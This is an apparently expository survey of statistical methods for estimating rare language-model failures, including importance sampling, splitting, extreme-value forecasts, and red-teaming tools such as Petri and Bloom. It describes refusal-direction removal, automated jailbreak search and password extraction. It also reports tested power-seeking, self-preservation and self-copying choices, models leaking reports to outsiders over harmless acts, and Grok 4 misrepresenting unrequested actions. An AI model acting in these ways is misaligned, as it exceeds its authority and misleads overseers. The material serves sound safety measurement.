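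The cross-entropy method also needs failures to get started, because a batch without any leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged. At an error rate of one in ten million, ten batches of 100,000 problems together have only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Where Kim and colleagues found no failures in a million trials, they could report only an upper bound on the failure rate, about five in a million at 99% confidence.

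### Rare answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues fixed the input and studied the randomness in the outputs. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests used tricks to get round the models' safety training. For each request, they took the answer that the model produces when it always chooses the likeliest next token, and then 10,000 answers sampled at random:

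| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer each | At least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would rate Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 as almost equally safe. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given a harmful answer to nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4 had.

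Some of the increase could come from the *judge*, a language model that scored each answer for harm. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to 63% of the requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers, but it may have erred more often on the other models.

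A request's *elicitation probability* is the probability that one sampled answer to it is harmful. To estimate it by importance sampling, Angell and colleagues needed an unsafe version of each model that gives harmful answers more often but otherwise writes much like the original. They compared the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly removed that direction while the model was writing. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

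A stronger change produces more harmful answers, but they are less like the ones the original model would give, so the weights become more uneven. Angell and colleagues limited this unevenness either by blending the two versions' probabilities at every token or by letting the original model take over after the first few tokens. After the switch, the two probabilities are the same, so the remaining tokens leave the weight unchanged. The researchers used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the change, the blend and the switching point.

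Estimates from 1,000 answers per request mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. With direct sampling, 500 answers would have only a 5% chance of including such a failure. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which the researchers tested on 20 leading but harmless questions each. It saved more samples on flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

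Angell and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities with fewer trials, which let them check how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rewrite the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. For Qwen2.5-7B, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability of a harmful answer from one in 5,000 to 45%. An estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict how often users will get harmful answers, though estimates for many wordings can be used in forecasts.

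Some of the reported changes are far larger, but their starting points are less certain. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to one question rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the most effective rewordings produce harmful answers, but no feasible number of samples could confirm a probability of five in a trillion. Importance sampling usually underestimates the probability when it misses a kind of failure, so the original probability may have been much higher.

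The savings can be larger for rarer events. Yang and colleagues also fixed the input, but trained the unsafe version by adjusting the model's parameters. Each round of training strengthens a signal that tends to accompany the failure, while a penalty keeps the new version close to the original. The signal doesn't have to define the failure. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could favour delete commands, but only trials that met a strict definition would count as failures.

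Tests of this method covered more than 300 events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, in GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, defined by whether certain tokens appeared in the text, the method was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below one in ten million. That figure accounts for the training the method requires.

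The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average. An event with a probability of one in a billion could be estimated at anywhere from one in 16 billion to one in 60 million. Direct sampling with 128 trials would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

### Multilevel splitting

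The cross-entropy method, as Kim and colleagues used it, learns only from failures. *Multilevel splitting* also learns from near misses. The tester needs a score for how close each trial came to failing, and a series of rising thresholds, L₁ to Lₖ, of which the last is failure itself. Since a trial can't pass a higher threshold without passing the lower ones, the probability of failure is a product:

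p = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ Lₖ, given score ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

If each factor is 0.1, multiplying six of them gives one in a million. The tester first runs 1,000 random trials and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest score among these becomes the first threshold. The tester then makes small random changes to the 100 trials until there are 1,000 again. A change is accepted only if the new trial scores above the threshold, and a further acceptance rule keeps the trials in the proportions they would have in real use. The tester selects the top 100 again and repeats the process.

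Reaching the sixth threshold takes 1,000 trials for the first level and 900 for each of the other five, or 5,500 in total. If all the trials were independent, the estimate would be accurate to within about 23%, and direct sampling would need 18.5 million trials to match it. In practice, the altered trials resemble the ones they came from. If each later set of 1,000 therefore gave only as much information as 250 independent trials, the error would rise to 43%, and splitting would still need about 960 times fewer trials than direct sampling at the same accuracy. Splitting would need only 900 more trials if the failure were ten times rarer, while direct sampling would need ten times as many.

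A good score can be hard to find because some failures have no near misses, or none that a tester knows how to recognise. For example, an agent that deletes a database may have done nothing unusual just before.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for random outputs to estimate how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The researchers cut a story at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version partly according to its reading difficulty. They then reweighted the results to correct for this selection. With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories would take, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. This method is also imprecise in the extreme tail, where some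 estimates changed by nearly their own size when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

Reading difficulty is a convenient score because it changes gradually as the text changes. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that either happens or doesn't would need a substitute score that changes more gradually. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

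### The cost of an underestimate

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied multilevel splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where only the inputs are random. Splitting relies on small changes, but replacing one word can change a text completely. They instead made small changes to the activations in the model's last layer. They used the gap between the target token and the model's top-ranked alternative as the score, and judged which changes were plausible using a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs.

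The splitting estimates were compared with those from Wu and Hilton's methods. Importance sampling often found no failures for the rarest targets, so it estimated their probability as zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. The splitting estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.

Which method is best then depends on how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss:

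loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

where p is the true probability and e the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. At a factor of 100, the losses are 3.6 and 94. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

Under this rule, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because its errors were mostly on the cautious side. When Parulekar and Liu penalised errors in both directions about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods did about the same on the two-layer model.

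A developer deciding whether to release a medical assistant would probably prefer an estimate that is too high. Someone dividing a fixed safety budget among 50 possible failures might prefer the less biased method, because overestimates could direct money to the wrong ones. A hidden tendency to overestimate is a poor substitute for a safety margin, so it seems better to start with the less biased estimate and multiply it by an explicit safety factor.

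The scoring may also explain why the two studies rank the older methods differently. Wu and Hilton found importance sampling better than quadratic logit decomposition, but only after adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This adjustment removed estimates of zero. Testers don't know the true probabilities in practice, so Parulekar and Liu used a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment.

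The new method can be wrong because the fitted distribution may be inaccurate in the tail, and because some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. The benchmark is also imprecise for the rarest events. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four failures, so the benchmark's estimate is uncertain by about 48%.

### Splitting with commercial models

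Outsiders usually can't access a commercial model's activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a form of splitting that needs only prompts and answers. It uses the vocabulary of a small auxiliary model to turn 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, so the tester can make small changes to the numbers instead of the text.

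In the tests on commercial models, a trial's score was the length of its answer, and the failure was usually an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes time and computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 33.5% of the last set of trials reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated failure rate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 trials, while direct sampling would have needed up to about 100,000 for the same precision.

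The estimated failure rate for GPT-5.4 on its "xhigh" reasoning setting was 1.3%, from 1,900 trials. In nearly all of these failures, the model used its whole allowance for hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

These figures apply only to RARETRAP's artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say their results are not estimates of how common the failure is in deployment. The prompts are random combinations of tokens, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them for Claude. The results also depend heavily on the choice of auxiliary model. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an over-long answer was 54.5% with the model's own vocabulary and 0.9% with another small model's.

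The method is more useful for comparing models on the same prompts. Across ten open models, all tested with the same auxiliary model, the rate of over-long answers ranged from 0.13% to 100%. The open models always output the most likely token, so only the inputs were random. The commercial models ran on their normal settings, so their outputs were random too. Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly in four set-ups and found that the method's average estimates agreed with the results, but they do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer failures.

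### Limits of these methods

The experiments cover a narrow range of systems, and several need access that only a developer has:

| Study | Where the randomness lies | What it tested | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | Next token in models of 1 to 4 layers | Model internals |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | The same benchmark | Model internals |
| Kim and colleagues | Mainly inputs | School maths, three small models | Answers |
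| Eshra and colleagues | Inputs; also outputs for commercial models | Over-long answers in 12 models, repetition in 10 | Answers |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs | Harm, flattery and invented facts in small open models | Model internals |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | Artificial events in two small models | Model internals |
| Dorman and colleagues | Outputs | Readability and text probability in one tiny model | Answers |

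The small scale is partly unavoidable. Researchers can check an estimate only by sampling directly, which is practical when the model is small or the failure is fairly common. The methods would be most valuable for very rare failures of large models, where nobody can check them this way. None of the experiments drew its inputs from real traffic, so their failure rates can't be converted directly into incidents per day.

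The judge's accuracy also limits these measurements. Deciding whether an answer is harmful is harder than counting tokens or checking a maths answer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000. A true failure rate of one in a million would then appear as about 11 in a million. If the judge instead missed half of the real failures, the estimate would only halve. For very rare failures, a judge's false alarms therefore matter more than its misses, unless the misses are systematic. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that a judge doesn't recognise.

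The most serious problem is failures that the sampler never reaches. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains a particular long password, and no score or signal would lead a tester to it. More trials from the same sampler wouldn't help, and repeated runs could give very similar estimates that are all too low.

Running random trials alongside the targeted ones offers some protection, because random trials don't depend on the tester's guesses about where failures occur. Suppose importance sampling gives a failure rate of one in a billion, and a million independent random trials produce no failures. By the rule of three, the random trials alone show only that the rate is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. The estimate of one in a billion holds only if the importance sampling covered every important way the system can fail.

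## Forecasting the worst cases from a small test set

A tester can also estimate the risk of rare failures without observing any. The tester measures how close each test query comes to causing a failure, tracks how the highest of these values grow with the number of queries, and extends the trend to the much larger number that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Anthropic's short account for general readers, which has the same title, compares the method to measuring the temperature of a lake at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold the water is further down.

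Forecasting failures can be safer than producing them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that importance sampling is designed to cause many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

### From test queries to a forecast

The forecast starts from each test query's elicitation probability, p, which can be above zero even if the query hasn't caused a failure yet. Jones and colleagues use it in five steps:

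1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries in real use, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest for the top 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of their rarity.
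5. Extend the line to 1 in n, where n is the number of queries in real use.

If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, the line is ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has a p of one in a million, and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a p of one in 10,000. The line through these two points gives the last three rows of this table:

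| Rarity of the query | p | −ln p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.000001 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 | 4.1 | −1.41 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.065 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. Taking the logarithm twice keeps the forecast probability p below 1. With a single logarithm, p would rise a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in rarity, reach 1 at 1 in 100,000 and then exceed it.

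### What extreme value theory contributes

The distribution of the average of many independent measurements tends towards a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual measurements vary. Extreme value theory has a similar result for the largest measurement, whose distribution tends towards one of three types under fairly general conditions. The Gumbel type has a tail that falls off roughly exponentially, the Fréchet type has a heavier tail, and the Weibull type has a tail that ends at an upper limit.

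A tester can therefore extrapolate the tail without knowing how risk varies among ordinary queries. The forecast assumes that the scores have an exponential tail, so ln S falls in a straight line as the score rises.

The theory doesn't determine which type applies to a given model, or how many queries a tester needs before the pattern appears. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type partly by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the error falls predictably as computing power increases. Searching through more queries for the worst one resembles a longer optimisation. They present this as intuition, so the case for the method rests mainly on the accuracy of its forecasts.

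### Three measures of risk

The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. It matters most when an attacker can find the most effective query and send it repeatedly.

The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. On the line in the example, about one query in 2.6 million produces the behaviour more than 10% of the time, and about one in 2.4 billion does so more than half the time.

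The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the chance of at least one failure from the first section, except that each query now has its own error rate. It can be high even when no single query is very risky. Counting only the riskiest 1% of queries, the line in the example gives these averages:

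| Queries | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 73% |

With a million queries, a failure is more likely than not, although even the worst query would usually get a safe answer.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out a particular fact. The researchers removed queries that contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it.

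The researchers then split the queries into small test sets and larger sets that simulated real use. Most test sets had between 100 and 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments had between 10,000 and 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, the version before it was trained as an assistant.

In most of the experiments, p was the probability that the model would write one specific sentence containing the fact, or the key word within that sentence. The researchers could calculate this directly, without sampling thousands of answers. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p for all the test queries, not just the ten riskiest. The typical errors, as multiples of the true value, were:

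| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 19 | 330 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's higher figure of 86% covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the typical error, a factor of 47, describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny.

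Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The baseline did especially badly on behaviour frequency, where its error grew from a factor of about 2,000 with 100 test queries to 11,000 with 1,000. More data probably gave it a better description of ordinary queries, which provide little information about the tail.

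The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can reveal the same fact in many different ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. The typical error was only a factor of 1.5, though these deployments had at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were much higher. When no test query had a probability above 50% but one in the deployment did, the method predicted this 75% of the time, a figure that doesn't account for false alarms.

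Angell and colleagues make a similar objection to hand-made substitutes for risk. They estimated harm with importance sampling, used those estimates in an extreme-value forecast, and report accurate predictions of both average and worst-case harm on new queries. Parulekar and Liu suggest that their own splitting method could also supply such estimates.

The forecasts can also help a red-teamer with a fixed budget choose between generating many queries with a cheap model and fewer with a better one. Choosing by forecast selected the option that found the riskier query 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always choosing the option that won more often overall would have been right 54% of the time.

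*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) forecasts what happens when attackers repeat the same queries, while all the forecasts above concern new queries. It uses a few attempts at each query to estimate how the success rate varies between queries, then calculates how many queries would succeed at least once in N attempts. In one of its simulated examples, a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time on average. By the paper's formula, 89% of the queries would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

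### Power-seeking and other misaligned choices

Failures can also arise without an attacker. Developers often give a model standing instructions for a particular job, called a *system prompt*, and an unusual system prompt might push the model towards bad decisions. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales, medicine and education. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. Of these questions, 41 were about power-seeking, 33 about self-preservation, and 33 about whether the model would copy itself or important information elsewhere.

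In one question, the model had to say whether it would rather analyse data for a government agency's existing policies or create new policies from scratch. Choosing to create new ones counted as power-seeking. The probability of the misaligned choice under a given system prompt was p, and the aim was to forecast the highest p among tens of thousands of prompts.

Across all three kinds of question, the method's average error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. But some of these forecasts were easy, because a system prompt in the test set had already made the model choose the misaligned option. When no system prompt had done so, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the error was 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined answers over groups of ten questions, the method was no better than the baseline by this measure, at 0.07 against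 0.06.

The Gumbel-tail method's advantage was much larger for behaviour frequency, the share of system prompts that lead the model to make the misaligned choice. Its typical error was a factor of 11, compared with about 12,500 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work. Preferring to write new policies is also a very mild form of power-seeking, so the experiment is better evidence about the forecasting method than about the danger.

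### Why forecasts go wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of a worst-query forecast into three main parts:

forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds

The forecast is noisy because it uses so few points. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score is plotted at about 1 in 1,000, but scores that high could easily occur once in 500 queries or once in 5,000. On average, the top scores are rarer than their plotted positions indicate, so the fitted line tends to be too steep and the forecast too high. If the tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast from 44 test queries for a deployment of 891 would be correct for a deployment 2.7 times as large. This bias may help explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low. A correction can remove the average bias but not the random variation.

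A straight-line forecast will be too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. A tail can belong to the Gumbel type and still curve over the range that matters, as the tail of a normal distribution does.

Ten points are too few to tell these cases apart. Statisticians describe the shape of a tail with an index, ξ, which is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavy one and negative for one with an upper limit. By a standard formula that Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, applies to language models, an estimate of ξ from ten points has a standard error of about 0.3. The two measurements in the example above give very different forecasts within that range:

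| Tail index, ξ | Forecast p for the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.1% |
| 0 (the Gumbel-tail method) | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 44% |

Zhou's experiments show that a small test can mislead. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make the tail of its toxicity scores much heavier, raising ξ by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard check. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Raw toxicity scores also falsely appeared heavy-tailed because they can't exceed 1. After a logarithmic transformation, the tails of all four models had an index between −0.18 and zero. This gives some support for assuming a near-exponential tail on a suitable scale, though for toxicity scores and not elicitation probabilities. Wang called the fitted severity curves in the first section "not a calibrated extrapolator" and used raw counts to estimate serious errors per million queries.

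The last part of the error, missing kinds of input, can only make the forecast too low. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in 100 million. A million-prompt test has about a 1% chance of including one of these, but about 100 would turn up among ten billion prompts in real use. If these prompts have little in common with the rest, the test scores contain no sign of them, and fitting a better curve can't help.

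### Forecasts on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They defined the risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from two families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the forecast was typically too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model. Larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to forecast.

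This is a harsh test of the method. Each test set had only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest in the original study, so the ten highest-scoring prompts made up nearly a quarter of it. Schwarzer and Niekum also chose the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst.

Elsewhere in their paper, the average forecast for offensive first words from a small Qwen3 model was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. Forecasts of three other quantities, including toxicity and the length of replies, were too high on average at all three sizes. Some of these were probably too high because the scores level off near an upper limit while the forecast line keeps rising. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by always adding the same safety margin.

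Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will usually represent future ones, so that developers can build test sets from earlier use or small trials. But attackers can change their methods in response to a new model, and people may put it to new uses. Their largest extrapolation of worst-query risk was only 900-fold, from 100 queries to 90,000. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase, and they could not check the method at that scale.

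### Training a model to be easier to forecast

If common inputs carry little information about rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, so that the scores of its riskiest inputs follow the line. At each training step, they randomly divide a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the highest test scores, compare its predictions with the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

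Training could also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one version of the training, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising an input's risk score, and penalises changes to the model's other behaviour.

The researchers tested this in two artificial settings. In a password game, a small language model had a secret password and instructions never to reveal it, while other prompts tried to extract it. Highly effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, three in each set of 935. A test set of 44 prompts would miss all three 87% of the time. Training cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on passwords the model hadn't seen. The typical error in the forecast probability fell from a factor of about 57 to 1.8. Training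 the model only to reduce the risk improved the forecast less than sixfold.

In the other setting, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. The new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, about the same as the 15-fold reduction from ordinary training to improve the agent's performance. The new method did better only after the researchers also used the training data to correct both sets of forecasts, when its reduction was 52-fold and that of ordinary training was 26-fold.

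The results on real prompts are weaker. In the first attempts with WildChat, training ruined the models, and most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence. A gentler version of the training, which is designed to keep each score and the spread of scores close to their original values, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

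Training against a risk score can also make it a worse measure of risk. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. The researchers checked longer replies from a larger model and found the password in 388 of 8,064 before training and in none afterwards. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 0.04%, or more if repeated replies to the same prompt tend to fail together.

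The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters. The method also needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of training inputs, so it saves work mainly when a developer will make many later forecasts from small tests. An outside evaluator who can't retrain the model can't use the method. Training improved forecasts when the test and deployment prompts came from different families of attack, but the researchers had included both families in the training. They did not test an unanticipated kind of attack.

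## Red-teaming: finding failures without measuring their frequency

Red-teaming is a search, by people or by other models, for inputs that make a system fail. A forecast requires test queries that resemble real ones, but a red-teamer can choose any input and follow up on those that seem likely to lead to a failure. Red-teaming can therefore show that a failure exists, but not how often it will occur in use.

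The number of failures an input causes depends on how often users send it and on its elicitation probability. Suppose a red-teamer finds a prompt that makes a model fail 30% of the time, and the model receives ten million requests a day. If one request in 10,000 resembles that prompt, these requests will cause 300 failures a day. If one in ten billion does, they will cause one failure about every nine years. The red-teamer can measure the 30% by repeating the prompt, but finding the prompt doesn't show how often users send it.

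Like automated red-teaming, importance sampling favours inputs that cause failures, but it corrects for this with weights. Automated red-teaming usually doesn't correct for it, so its results can't be read as probabilities, as Eshra and colleagues observe.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured the difference between finding a failure and estimating its rate. They tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if it fell over.

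The researchers wanted to predict which starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the pose of the body, would lead to a failure. But a typical fully trained humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to train a predictor. They therefore used records from the agents' own training, when earlier, weaker versions failed much more often. They trained a neural network on these records to estimate the probability of failure from the starting condition. To find a failure, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the fully trained agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

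| Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimates had to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

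Estimating the failure rate saved fewer trials than searching for a failure, because an estimate has to cover every important kind of failure and a search can stop at the first. With a perfect predictor of failure, the fastest search would run the single riskiest starting condition repeatedly. The best estimate comes from sampling each condition in proportion to its normal probability times the square root of its probability of failure, then correcting the result with importance weights. If one condition is 100 times as likely as another to cause a failure, its sampling probability is then raised only ten times as much, which leaves more trials for the less risky conditions.

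Random testing could easily have made the humanoid agent look safe. A 95% chance of finding even one fall required over 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent's entire training used. The directed search took about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. The directed search works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to the failures of its weaker versions, so the predictor could miss a new kind of failure that appears late in training.

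### Language models that test language models

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the search for a chatbot's failures. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Without special training, the first model wrote 500,000 conversational questions, and 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) were offensive.

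The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for drawing out offensive answers. The share of questions that did so rose to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The model was mostly exploiting one weakness repeatedly. A stronger penalty for departing from the original style of question produced more variety but fewer offensive answers.

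The chatbot was the same in both tests, so the increase from 3.7% to 40% reflects only the change in questions. Neither figure is a failure rate for real users, because another model wrote the questions. Both figures also depend on the classifier, which the researchers warn can miss whole kinds of failure.

Human testers and language models write different kinds of test questions. In a set of questions written by paid human testers, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the first set of generated questions and at most 19% after reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks by human red-teamers. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types of model showed no clear trend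 with size. Developers can use such comparisons to choose a training method, but not to predict how many users will receive a harmful answer.

### Petri and Bloom

An agent's failures may depend on tools, files and a long series of events, so a list of questions is not enough to test it. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automatically builds scenarios with these elements. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a plain-language description of a situation to explore. An auditor model plans the scenario, plays the user, and invents tools and the results they return. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

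The first tests covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. In some scenarios, the model worked for a fictional company and came across evidence of wrongdoing while doing a routine task. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders, especially when their instructions gave them a lot of autonomy. A few of these attempts were over supposed wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. An agent that misreads a situation this way could leak private information, so the finding is useful even without an estimate of how often this happens.

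Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models each ran all of them, producing 362 transcripts per target model. These transcripts aren't a random sample of real use, and Anthropic says the absolute scores depend on a "largely arbitrary" mix of scenarios. Even in a random sample, 362 transcripts without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.8%. Comparisons between models on the same scenarios are more informative. For example, Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them.

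Anthropic also released Bloom, a tool that tests one chosen behaviour in depth. It works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). The first model analyses the behaviour, the second writes scenarios that could draw it out, the third plays the user and any tools, and the fourth scores the conversation from 1 to 10. Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

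Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for exploration and Bloom for measurement. Bloom measures how often a behaviour occurs in scenarios written to provoke it. A result of 20% would mean that the behaviour occurred in one in five of those scenarios, and would not measure how often it occurs in conversations with users.

To test Bloom, the researchers instructed models to show ten quirks and compared them with ordinary versions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The best judge's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

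Scores depended heavily on which model played the user. One quirk was to become more and more peppy during a conversation. The model with this quirk scored about six points higher than the ordinary model when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. A low Bloom score can therefore mean that the target rarely misbehaves or that the model playing the user is bad at provoking misbehavior.

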